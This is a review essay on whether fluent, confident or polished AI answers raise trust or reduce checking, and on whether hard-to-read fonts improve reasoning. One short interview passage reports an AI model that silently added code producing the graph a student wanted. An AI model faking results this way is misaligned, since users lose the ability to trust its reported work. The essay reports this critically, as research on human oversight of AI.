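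Ordinary differences in writing quality don't consistently change how much readers trust a text, either. *LLM or Human?* (2026) compared research abstracts written by people, edited by a language model, or written entirely by a model. Readers' ratings differed most on clarity and conciseness, and much less consistently on trust. One participant thought a human-written abstract might be a language model's because it was badly written.

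### Length and confident wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested the effects of length and confident wording separately, using models now several generations old. Participants read a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They mostly lacked the knowledge to answer the questions themselves.

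In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models gave by default. Steyvers and colleagues compared the participants' estimates with the probability that each model itself assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see. The AUC here is the probability that a right answer gets a higher estimate than a wrong one:

| Model and task | Model's own probabilities | People reading the explanations |
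|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The explanations conveyed little of the available information about how likely the model was to be right. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the answers were right, partly because the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The two models got only 55% and 50% of the questions right. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have overestimated it here even if she had ignored the style of the answers.

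It was reasonable for participants to go along with the models. They chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%.

The second experiment, with 179 people, is more informative about polish. The researchers had the models write nine kinds of explanation, combining three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The third and shortest kind gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

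More confident wording made people much surer that an answer was right. So did length. People were surer of an answer when it came with a long explanation than with a short one, and surer with a short explanation than with a bare statement. For long against short explanations, Steyvers and colleagues reported a Bayes factor of 25, meaning that the data were 25 times more likely if length had an effect than if it had none.

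The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the data were about four times more likely if length made no difference to discernment than if it did. This is good evidence that a longer explanation can raise belief without being more useful. It doesn't show that people respond to the number of words itself, because a long explanation also contains more reasons, and readers may think an answer supported by several reasons is more likely to be right. That would be sensible if it were harder for the model to produce reasons for wrong answers, but it evidently wasn't.

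People's response to "I am sure" is also reasonable in principle, but in this experiment the phrase was unrelated to the model's chances of being right. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the probability the model assigned to its answer, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked whether length affects people's ability to catch a mistake. They gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking questions, each with an answer and a step-by-step explanation from GPT-5. Eight of the answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had left the reasoning alone but planted an error in the final conclusion, so that a careful reader could find the mistake without looking anything up. Participants had to say whether each answer was correct. The researchers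 then estimated the following rates, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people caught | 25% (13 to 42) | 54% (36 to 71) | 31% (17 to 49) |
| Right answers that people accepted | 71% (53 to 85) | 81% (72 to 88) | 80% (54 to 93) |

The pattern across answer lengths may come from the questions rather than from length itself. Friedman and colleagues did not write each answer at three lengths, but sorted answers of 42 to 150 words into thirds afterwards. The three groups shared seven wrong answers, an average of fewer than three each, so one or two easy questions among the medium-length answers could have produced the whole pattern. The intervals are wide, and they may still be too narrow because the analysis allowed for differences between questions but not between people. Length could also explain the pattern if short answers give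 readers too little to test and long ones tire them. *Plausibility as Failure* describes something similar among people who evaluated chatbot answers over three rounds and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser.

The more striking result may be that participants caught only about half of the errors at best, at any length. They missed the rest even though they knew that their job was to judge the answer, and the conclusion contradicted the reasoning directly above it.

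### The same words in a chat window

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants got the same information, word for word, as a static encyclopedia page, as a video of a chatbot typing out its answer, or as a voice assistant reading it aloud. Half of the answers contained errors, which were either factual mistakes or contradictions, such as advice to make loud noises near a wolf so that it would not notice you.

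Discernment, the difference between the ratings people gave to accurate and inaccurate answers, was lower for the voice than for the static page in both experiments. For the typing chatbot, it was lower than for the static page in the second experiment (*p* = .029) but not reliably different in the first (*p* = .21). Branding the sources as ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia, rather than leaving them unbranded, made no difference.

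Anderl and colleagues also asked how easy the information was to understand, which few studies of AI answers do. On a seven-point scale, the averages were:

| | Static page | Typing chatbot | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 5.97 | 5.95 | 5.61 |
| Second experiment | 5.90 | 5.77 | 5.45 |

The typing chatbot was no easier to understand than the static page, so greater ease can't explain why people were worse at judging its answers in the second experiment. The voice was the hardest to understand, yet people still found it more credible than the static page, so something else must have outweighed the difficulty. Both the chatbot and the voice made people feel more as if they were dealing with an intelligent being, and people who felt this more strongly tended to find the information more credible. Spoken answers are also harder to go back over than written ones.

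People who found the information easier to process rated it as more credible, as the fluency account predicts. But the researchers did not vary ease by itself, and someone who already knows about wolves or the Titanic might find an answer both easier to process and more credible for that reason.

A more recent experiment suggests that the effect of a chat window is not specific to AI. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, gave 405 people in Poland four health texts, two of them true and two false. One of the false texts promoted drinking urine as a treatment. The texts appeared as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a post on a discussion forum. Readers rated the credibility of each from 1 to 5:

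| | Article | ChatGPT | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True texts | 3.17 | 3.09 | 3.20 |
| False texts | 2.17 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The format did not reliably affect how credible people found the true texts, but they found false ones more credible in the chat than in the article, and most credible on the forum. Few people would call a forum post polished, so polish is a poor explanation for this pattern. The forum page also showed a username that hinted at medical expertise, and the article came with a photograph, so the formats differed in more than conversational style. There were only two false texts, so the result may not apply to many others. People who used language models more often did not find the ChatGPT versions detectably more or less credible.

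The manager's report looks more like an article than a chat. On this evidence, she might judge an invented figure a little more critically in the report than in a conversation with the model.

### Watching the model reason

Many AI systems now show some of the working that a model writes before its answer, called a reasoning trace. A trace makes an answer look more thorough, and it could help a reader find a mistake. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic questions like those in the American law school admission test. Everyone could ask an AI for help. One group saw only its answers, another saw its answers and a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning and then had to press a button to see the answer. At the end, participants guessed how many questions they had got right.

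| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Appeal (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Both kinds of trace made people trust the AI more and find it more appealing, meaning more interesting, exciting and novel, but neither improved their scores. Fernandes and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable. People who found the AI more appealing overestimated their scores by more, even after accounting for trust. Trust no longer predicted overestimation once the analysis accounted for appeal. The researchers suggest that people mistook a fluent, pleasant exchange for a sign that they were doing well.

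That is possible, but the table gives some reason for doubt. Participants' estimates of their own scores were almost identical in the three groups. The full-trace group overestimated by more because it got fewer questions right, and the summary group's overestimate was not reliably larger than that of people who saw only answers. So the traces may have had little effect on how well people thought they did. Trust and appeal were also closely related, which makes it hard to tell which of them matters, and the researchers did not vary either one directly.

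Fernandes and colleagues analyzed the questionnaire's ratings of appeal but left out its separate section on clarity and ease of use, which is closer to processing fluency. A full trace was probably hard to read, and several participants complained about its length. The full traces also came from a different, smaller model, because GPT-5 provides only summaries, so that model's writing style might explain the lower scores in that group.

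The large overestimates in all three groups also have a simpler explanation. The researchers had chosen questions that the AI got right only half the time. A participant who expected it to do as well as usual and mostly followed its advice could easily have guessed that she got eight out of ten.

### Fluency and the rest of the polish

There isn't much evidence that fluency by itself makes people overrate AI answers. Rough translations and distorted videos lowered people's trust, but the translations were also hard to understand and the videos looked tampered with. None of these experiments changed only how smoothly a chatbot's answer read while keeping its facts, length and tone the same. A small effect like those in the research on trivia statements could well exist undetected.

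The evidence is better for other features of polished answers. Confident wording and added explanation can make people more confident in an answer without making it more accurate, and a chat format can sometimes make false information seem more credible. Ease of reading doesn't explain these effects well, since long explanations take more effort to read and the spoken answers were the hardest to understand.

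Difficulty telling accurate fluent texts from inaccurate ones is a separate problem, which would remain even if fluency had no effect on ratings. Worse prose might not solve it. If a clumsy report made the manager trust every figure a little less, the incorrect 38% would still look as good as the correct figures around it.

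## Do people check polished AI output less often?

To find out whether the hospital manager would look for the source of the 38%, researchers have to record what people do with AI output, not just what they believe. A few have done this, although they were mostly interested in something other than polish.

### Conversations that produce documents and code

The largest dataset comes from Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models. Its AI Fluency Index, published in February 2026, uses "fluency" to mean skill at working with AI, not ease of reading. Anthropic lists 24 behaviours that it considers signs of this skill, 11 of which can show up in a conversation with Claude. It used a Claude model to record which of the 11 appeared in each of 9,830 conversations from one week in January.

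In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users gave more instructions in these conversations than in the other 8,621, but they questioned the results less:

| What users did | Difference when there was an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
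| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined earlier answers | +9.7 |
| Asked Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps. With this many conversations, even the smallest gap is at least twice its standard error, provided the conversations are independent. How much the gaps matter depends on how often users normally check facts. A fall of 3.7 percentage points is modest if they check in 40% of conversations, but it is nearly half of all checking if they check in 8%.

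Anthropic also found that users who refined Claude's answers over several turns were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as those who didn't, and four times as likely to point out missing context. Since users refined more when there was an artifact, one might have expected them to question more too, which makes the gaps more surprising.

Anthropic suggests that users may treat artifacts as finished because they look polished and functional. It gives two other explanations. Accuracy may matter less for many artifacts, since someone designing an app screen has fewer facts to check than someone writing a legal analysis. Or users may do their checking elsewhere, by running the code, testing the app or showing a draft to a colleague. If the manager asked Claude for her report and then called the payroll department about the 38%, the Index would not record the call.

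The table also suggests that people who explain their goal and give examples at the start may have less missing context to point out later, because they have already supplied much of it. This wouldn't explain why they checked fewer facts.

Anthropic compared conversations that had artifacts with conversations that didn't, but it did not measure polish. A rough script counts as an artifact, and Claude's ordinary chat answers, which don't count, are well written too. In its advice to users, Anthropic nonetheless says its data show that polished outputs coincide with less critical evaluation. The gaps between the two groups are compatible with polish reducing checking, but they fit the other explanations about equally well.

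### Recording the websites people visit

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded some of the checking that Anthropic could not see. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer beside each. For each person, three of the answers were right and three were wrong. For example, when the question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, some participants saw the right answer (bottlenose dolphins) and others saw a wrong one (Asian elephants). Participants could question the chatbot further, click a button for a web search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

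People differed widely in how much they checked. For each of the six questions, 82 participants visited at least one ordinary website, not counting other chatbots or AI summaries. Another 63 never visited one, and the remaining 54 checked some answers but not others. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between people accounted for about 90% of the variation that the measured factors didn't explain.

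How often people looked elsewhere did not differ detectably between the chatbot's right and wrong answers. A rough conversion of the model's estimate to percentage points gives a difference of less than one point, with an interval of about 4 points either way. Yazan and colleagues conclude that whether people verify an answer depends mainly on their existing attitudes, particularly their trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer's properties.

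The evidence about trust is weaker than that conclusion implies. People who trusted chatbots more visited fewer ordinary websites, and the share of questions they checked was roughly 20 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of trust. But participants rated their trust at the end, after half of the chatbot's answers had been wrong. Those who looked things up would have discovered some of those errors and might have trusted chatbots less as a result, which could explain part of the correlation.

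Participants also visited ordinary websites more often when they rated a question as hard for the chatbot. This fits the checking inequality, because the chatbot is more likely to be wrong on a hard question. But they gave the rating after answering, so they could have rated a question as hard because a website contradicted the chatbot.

### Could the experiment have detected an effect of polish?

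Yazan and colleagues varied how warm the chatbot was. Half of the participants saw neutral answers, and the others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Both versions were short, tidy and linked to sources, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a rough answer.

Warmth had no detectable effect on visits to ordinary websites, but the estimate is very imprecise. By the same rough conversion, the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 17 percentage points in the share of questions that people checked to a rise of about 8. An effect as large as the gaps in Anthropic's data could easily have gone undetected. The experiment would have had the same problem if it had instead shown polished answers to half of the participants and rough ones to the other half.

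The estimate for right and wrong answers is much more precise because every participant saw both, so each person can be compared with themselves and large differences between people matter less. An experiment on polish could also give everyone both rough and polished answers, though this might exaggerate the contrast.

People were more likely to choose the chatbot's wrong answer when the chatbot was warm (*p* = .030). The estimated effect for right answers was almost the same size but just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = .057). Yazan and colleagues consider the effect on wrong answers especially worrying because the effect on right answers was not significant. But warmth may have made people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong.

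The amount of checking in the experiment is probably a poor guide to how much people check in everyday life. Every question came with a search button, participants knew the extension was recording them, and most people who started the survey left when they learned they would have to install the extension. Those who stayed may have been unusually patient or comfortable with technology.

Checking also didn't reliably help. People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which websites disagree. People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall, but they did no better than usual on the questions where they consulted more of them. People who use several tools may therefore have been more accurate because of other differences between them and the rest, not because they used the tools.

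Yazan and colleagues also review experiments that compared chatbots with search engines or with no AI. In one by Kaiser and colleagues, people using ChatGPT visited fewer outside websites than people using Google and did the task equally well. In one by Kim and colleagues, people with access to AI checked medical answers less and did worse. Neither experiment isolates the effect of polish, because a chatbot gives a direct answer as well as tidy prose. They do show that checking less can worsen performance or leave it unchanged, depending on how good the answers are.

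### Giving up on "I don't know"

A person who can't tell whether an answer is right can also decline to use it. In summer 2026, news reports described research in which AI advice nearly ended people's willingness to do this. The original paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), reports five experiments with 3,132 people.

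Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could leave any question blank or write that they didn't know. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that the AI system they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong. They never told participants which system it was.

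In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a replication with stored AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also varied the incentive for accuracy, with some participants earning $0.10 for each right answer, losing $0.10 for each wrong one and getting nothing for declining. Participants had to ask for the AI's answer except in Study 4, where it appeared automatically.

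| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no reward | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, reward | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no reward | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, reward | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no reward | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, reward | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so they must have missed some that they would otherwise have got right. Many probably copied whatever they saw. Each of the six questions had three stored answers. By the researchers' answer key, one of the 18 answers was correct (a green turtle) and another was partly acceptable (a white football kit with blue trim, when the real one is white and red). Someone who copied every answer would have got about 6% or 11% right, depending on whether the second counts, which is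 close to what people with AI scored when there was no reward.

People with AI were also much more confident. Only Study 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without a reward, average confidence was 30 for people without AI and 76 for people with it. With a reward, the averages were 38 and 74.

The reward made people more careful. In Study 2, they asked the AI about 4.9 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.4 when it wasn't. In Study 3, where a reminder of the payments appeared with every question, the figures were 4.5 and 5.3. People with AI also got more answers right when there was a reward. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the reward's effect on people's willingness to decline questions, but this didn't happen in any of the three experiments. In Studies 3 and 4, the reward raised the share of declined questions by about 6 points among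 people with AI and by 5 to 9 points among those without it.

### Was fluency responsible?

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. They offer this as one interpretation and list others, such as trust in AI or a feeling that committing to an answer is easier when one is already available. *How AI makes people confidently wrong*, a newsletter excerpt reposted on the blog beSpacific, instead presents fluency as the mechanism that the research revealed. It also states that accuracy drops by a third, but accuracy without a reward fell by about two-thirds, from 27.5% to 9.2%.

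The experiments can't test the fluency explanation because they compared having a suggested answer with having none, and all of the AI's answers were fluent. A colleague's scribbled note giving the same colour for the turtle might have had the same effect. Testing the explanation would have required showing some participants the same wrong answers in clumsy prose or as a single word.

Ordinary trust could explain much of the result. The researchers argue that participants can't have been sensibly relying on a good tool, because it was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that and got no feedback. When the researchers tried the same questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest one but were often right about the others. A participant used to such systems had good reason to expect a right answer, however it was written.

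When the gain for a right answer equals the loss for a wrong one, answering earns money on average if the chance of being right is above 50%. If we read confidence ratings as probabilities, people with AI put that chance at about 74%, so answering made sense given their belief, but they lost money because the belief was wrong. At the rates in Study 2, the average person with AI would have lost about 38 cents over six questions, compared with about 7 cents for the average person without it. The study doesn't establish whether the belief came from fluent wording, past experience with AI or simply having an answer available.

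Declining to answer is also different from checking. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people who rejected the AI's answer had looked it up elsewhere, so the extra right answers people gave when offered a reward could have come from a search, memory or a guess. The hospital manager's situation is also less extreme, because most of the figures in her report are right. The researchers say it is untested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually correct.

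### The reasons people give

Surveys and interviews can at least show how often people think they check AI output. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, 38% reported always verifying the output, 51% verifying it selectively and 11% never verifying it.

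People often mention the stakes when explaining whether they check AI output. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents checked anything that would go to a client or might embarrass them, while others skipped checking because they used AI only for fun. People also mention the time checking takes. One respondent said, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." One participant in *Calibrated Trust* came close to stating the checking inequality, saying they were more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would do more harm, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer seemed less logical.

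Experts can reasonably rely on their own knowledge, but people can overestimate what they know. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers about it. The manager knows a lot about nursing, so she might feel able to judge a turnover cost at a glance, even if she has never calculated one.

About 11% of the people who answered Kelley and colleagues' question said they checked when something looked suspicious, absurd or at odds with what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who follow this rule will miss errors that are hard to spot. Polish could also plausibly reduce how often these people check, by removing the rough spots that would have made them suspicious.

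People sometimes accept AI output long before they see any sign that it is wrong. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*. One had used an AI system to write code for a graph. The graph looked right, and the student found the problem only by changing the data and seeing that the graph stayed the same. The model had added a function that generated the result the student wanted to see.

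### People who assume the output is wrong

Viana and colleagues describe many of the students as assuming that output is wrong until checked, no longer waiting for something to look wrong. Of the 36 students, 31 verified answers outside the model and 12 compared the answers of different models. One reported having no "inherent faith" in what a model produced. For someone who applies this rule strictly, polish should make little difference to the decision to check, because they still think an error is likely however good the text looks.

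Following the rule takes a lot of work, and some students responded by using AI less. One stopped asking for research papers after getting too many fake ones, because sorting through them would take as long as finding real papers. Of the 36 students, 22 had given up on AI for at least some tasks because it was too much trouble. Giving up on AI is also a response to the work of checking, but a study that counted only checks would miss it, since these students have no AI output to check for those tasks.

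The graduate students in the study may have had more reason and more opportunity to check AI output than most people. Accuracy is part of their job, they have access to academic sources, and almost all of them had noticed AI systems inventing things.

### How far to believe self-reports

Surveys differ widely on how often people check AI output. *Calibrated Trust* cites one international survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content and another in which 66% of employees relied on it without checking. Its own participants reported checking much more. Question wording probably explains some of the difference, since "always" could mean opening a source for every claim or rereading every answer. Some participants also contradicted themselves, saying they always verified AI output but also accepted its summaries uncritically.

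People may also understate how much they check. When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only 33 described checking every answer, but 82 had visited an ordinary website for every question. Some of the 82 may not have thought of a quick search as checking, or may not have thought it worth mentioning.

People's general inclination to think critically about AI only weakly predicts how often they report checking its output. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire to measure this inclination in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, then asked people to judge a set of chatbot statements. Questionnaire scores explained about 2% of the variation in how often people said they had verified the statements, and 6% of the variation in how accurately they judged them. Participants had been told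 that they didn't need search engines or other AI tools, which may have discouraged checking and weakened the link. Lau and colleagues also propose that fluent text makes people feel less need to scrutinize it, but they didn't test this.

Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they skipped checks mainly because the task was unimportant, they trusted AI or they lacked time. Polish was not among the main reasons. This is weak evidence against an effect of polish, because people often don't notice where a feeling of ease comes from. Someone who trusts a system partly because it writes well might just say that it is usually accurate.

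### Measuring polish, payoff and checking together

None of these studies varied polish, asked people how worthwhile they thought a check would be, and recorded whether they checked. Most measured only one or two of these, and some only partly:

| Study | Polish | Estimated payoff of checking | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not measured | Not measured | Only what users wrote in the chat |
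| Yazan and colleagues | Varied warmth only | Perceived difficulty for the chatbot | Pages visited |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Not varied | Varied the reward; measured confidence once | Not recorded |
| Kelley and colleagues | Not varied | Reasons in people's own words | Self-reports |
| *Calibrated Trust* | Not varied | Reasons in people's own words | Self-reports |
| Viana and colleagues | Not varied | Reasons in people's own words | Self-reports |
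| Lau and colleagues | Not varied | Not measured | Self-reports |

The experiment by Yazan and colleagues comes closest to answering this question, and its results suggest how large an effect of polish to expect. The 82 people who always visited another website and the 63 who never did may well have behaved the same way with rougher answers. If so, polish could change the behaviour of only the 54 selective checkers, about 27% of the sample. If it halved their checking, from half of the questions to a quarter, checking in the whole sample would fall by only about 7 percentage points.

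A drop of 7 points would matter in an organisation that produces thousands of reports, but it would be hard to detect. If one group saw only polished answers and another only rough ones, and people varied as much as they did in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, researchers would need more than 600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Showing everyone both kinds of answer would require far fewer people.

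Such an experiment should also record whether people find the errors, because the number of pages they open may be misleading. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites research by Zhou and colleagues in which more readable explanations helped people detect mistakes. If polish had that effect too, a reader could open fewer pages and still catch as many errors.

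## Does hard-to-read text make people think more carefully?

If text that is easy to read discourages analytic thinking, text that is hard to read might encourage it. In *Overcoming Intuition* (2007), Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre proposed that a feeling of difficulty makes people suspect that their first answer may be wrong, so they think more slowly and carefully. Faint print can produce this feeling too, because someone who struggles to read it may conclude that the question itself is hard and give it more thought.

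Alter and colleagues reported four experiments. In the first and fourth, people reasoned better when the print was hard to read. In the second, people who read difficult lettering relied less on superficial features of a persuasive message. In the third, participants who furrowed their brows relied less on intuitive shortcuts. Schwarz et al. explain that furrowing the brow makes many tasks feel harder, from thinking of arguments to recognising names.

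In the first experiment, which became famous, 40 Princeton students took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, 5 machines need 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines would need to make 100 widgets. The correct answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes and all 100 work at the same time, but the pattern suggests 100 minutes. The arithmetic is easy for anyone who doubts their first answer, so psychologists use the test to measure whether people stop to reflect.

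Half of the students read the puzzles in clear black type and solved an average of 1.90 out of three. The other half read them in small, pale grey italics and solved an average of 2.45. Collins (2025) notes in *The study that just won’t die* that 10% of the students who read the clear type solved all three, compared with 65% of those who read the grey type.

Collins was responding to a Harvard Business Review article about introducing AI tools. The article recommends harder-to-read fonts for AI transcription software to help people find and correct errors. It links to a review that, according to Collins, contains nothing about fonts and accuracy. He traces the advice to the 2007 experiments.

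### Seventeen experiments with the same puzzles

Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, 13 of them their own. The 7,367 participants solved an average of 1.43 puzzles in clear fonts and 1.42 in hard-to-read ones. The 95% interval for the effect of hard-to-read fonts runs from 0.06 fewer puzzles solved to 0.05 more, so any benefit is probably less than a tenth of the benefit in the original experiment.

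A single online experiment supplied 5,191 of these people, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The other 16 studies average 1.57 for clear fonts and 1.53 for hard ones. Only the original study found a significant benefit from hard fonts. Meyer later learned of another, from a classroom at Dartmouth College, but one more positive result is weak evidence against an average difference this close to zero.

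The original result was probably due to chance. The whole difference came from the widget puzzle, which 16 of the 20 students in the hard-font group solved, compared with 4 of the 20 in the clear-font group. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. If half of the clear-font group had solved it too, the groups would have differed by only 0.25 puzzles (*p* = .36). With 20 people in each group, a difference must reach a *d* of about 0.64 to be statistically significant, so any significant difference in a study this small will look large.

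The hard fonts were difficult enough to notice. In the large online experiment, people rated the hard one 3.7 out of 5 for difficulty and the clear one 1.8. Meyer and colleagues also looked for people or settings for which hard print might help:

| Who took the test, and where | Clear font | Hard font |
|---|---|---|
| Yale undergraduates | 2.16 | 2.09 |
| People who solved all three puzzles after hints | 2.46 | 2.45 |
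| People who had never seen the puzzles | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| On paper | 1.73 | 1.75 |
| On a screen | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| In a laboratory | 1.46 | 1.37 |
| In a public place | 1.91 | 2.00 |

None of these differences is reliable. Even if the small advantage for hard-to-read print in public places (*p* = .23) were real, it might not come from better thinking. People approached by a researcher on campus can look at the sheet and walk away. If pale print puts off the least motivated people, those who stay will do better on average.

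The results in the row on hints answer an objection from Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley, who argued in 2013 that difficulty prompts thought, but that more thought improves the answers only of people able to solve the puzzles. In two of the experiments, Meyer and colleagues told people after their first attempt that the tempting answers were wrong, then let them try again. The 2,145 people who then had all three right were clearly able to solve the puzzles, but the font had made no difference to how well they did on the first attempt. Hard print also gave no detectable advantage to people with high scores on a test of abstract reasoning.

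Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2021), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, tested whether weak number skills might hide a benefit of hard-to-read fonts. Among 310 people, a hard-to-read font made no difference at any level of number skill, or on puzzles without arithmetic, similar to the one about Mary's father and his five daughters. In a second experiment, with 311 people, simply telling participants to pay attention and reflect improved scores on those non-arithmetic puzzles substantially. Some people could evidently have done better by thinking more, but the hard-to-read font didn't lead them to do so.

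Sirota and colleagues also updated the combined analysis to cover 18 studies and estimated the effect at *g* = −0.01, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.03. The data were about 150 times more likely if hard-to-read fonts have no effect on how well people solve the maths puzzles than if they help.

### Arguments, trick questions and bets

The fourth of the 2007 experiments used syllogisms, short logical arguments like the one about chemists and beekeepers. Alter and colleagues gave 41 students six of them but analysed only the two of medium difficulty, because nearly everyone solves the easy ones and few people solve the hardest. The students got 64% of those two right in the hard-to-read font and 42% in the clear one.

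Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated this experiment in *Many Labs 2*, a project in which many laboratories retested well-known findings. The original authors recommended looking only at people who took the test in English in a laboratory, since those taking it online could enlarge the text. These 2,580 people solved an average of 1.10 syllogisms in the hard-to-read font and 1.13 in the clear one. The result was almost the same in the full sample of 6,935.

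Answering trick questions is closer to what the hospital manager has to do. When researchers ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people tend to answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. To avoid the mistake, they have to notice an error in a sentence that sounds fine. Song and Schwarz reported in 2008 that people were more likely to notice it when the print was hard to read.

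Meyer and colleagues asked 539 people waiting for a fireworks display in Boston the question. "Two" was the answer given by 69% of those who read it in clear print and 66% of those who read it in hard-to-read print, which is not a reliable difference. Song and Schwarz had told their participants to look out for faulty questions, but Meyer and colleagues had not, so hard-to-read print might still help readers who already expect mistakes.

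Some results are slightly more favourable to the alarm theory. People who bet on American football tend to back the stronger team even when a points handicap cancels its advantage. Across 20 online experiments with 12,449 responses, Meyer and colleagues found that 61.5% backed the favourite when the question was in clear print and 60.0% when it was in hard-to-read print (*p* = .07). The difference was reliable only when people backed the favourite by answering "yes". More people may have answered at random when the question was hard to read. However, people who took longer were also less likely to back the favourite, which fits the alarm theory better.

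*A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample* (Korn, Ries and colleagues, 2017) offers the best recent evidence for the theory. The framing effect is people's tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. In the classic example, a disease threatens 600 people, and one of two programmes will certainly save 200 of them. People choose that programme more often when they read that 200 people will live than that 400 will die.

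In a preregistered online experiment with 732 people, the clear font led to 68% choosing the certain option in the gain version and 36% in the loss version, a gap of 32 percentage points. With the hard-to-read font, the figures were 62% and 42%, a gap of 20 points. The difference between the gaps was just significant in a one-sided test (*p* = .044), which counts only evidence in the predicted direction.

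Both percentages moved towards 50%, as they would if more people had answered at random. However, the participants also answered a control question in which one option was better on average, and the font didn't detectably affect how many chose it, which makes random answers a less likely explanation. A stronger reason to doubt the result is that two earlier experiments, with 158 and 271 people, found no reliable effect, and neither did all three experiments combined. Korn and colleagues think the need for such a large sample limits the practical use of hard-to-read fonts.

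### Learning and memory

Teachers had a separate reason to be interested in hard fonts, which was that they might help students remember what they read. Some kinds of extra work, such as spacing out study sessions, slow people down but improve their memory. Psychologists call these desirable difficulties, and in 2011 Diemand-Yauman and colleagues reported that hard fonts were one of them. In a laboratory experiment with fewer than 30 people, participants remembered more of what they had read in hard fonts. In a second experiment, high school students given class materials in hard fonts did better in their assessments than students given the same materials in ordinary fonts.

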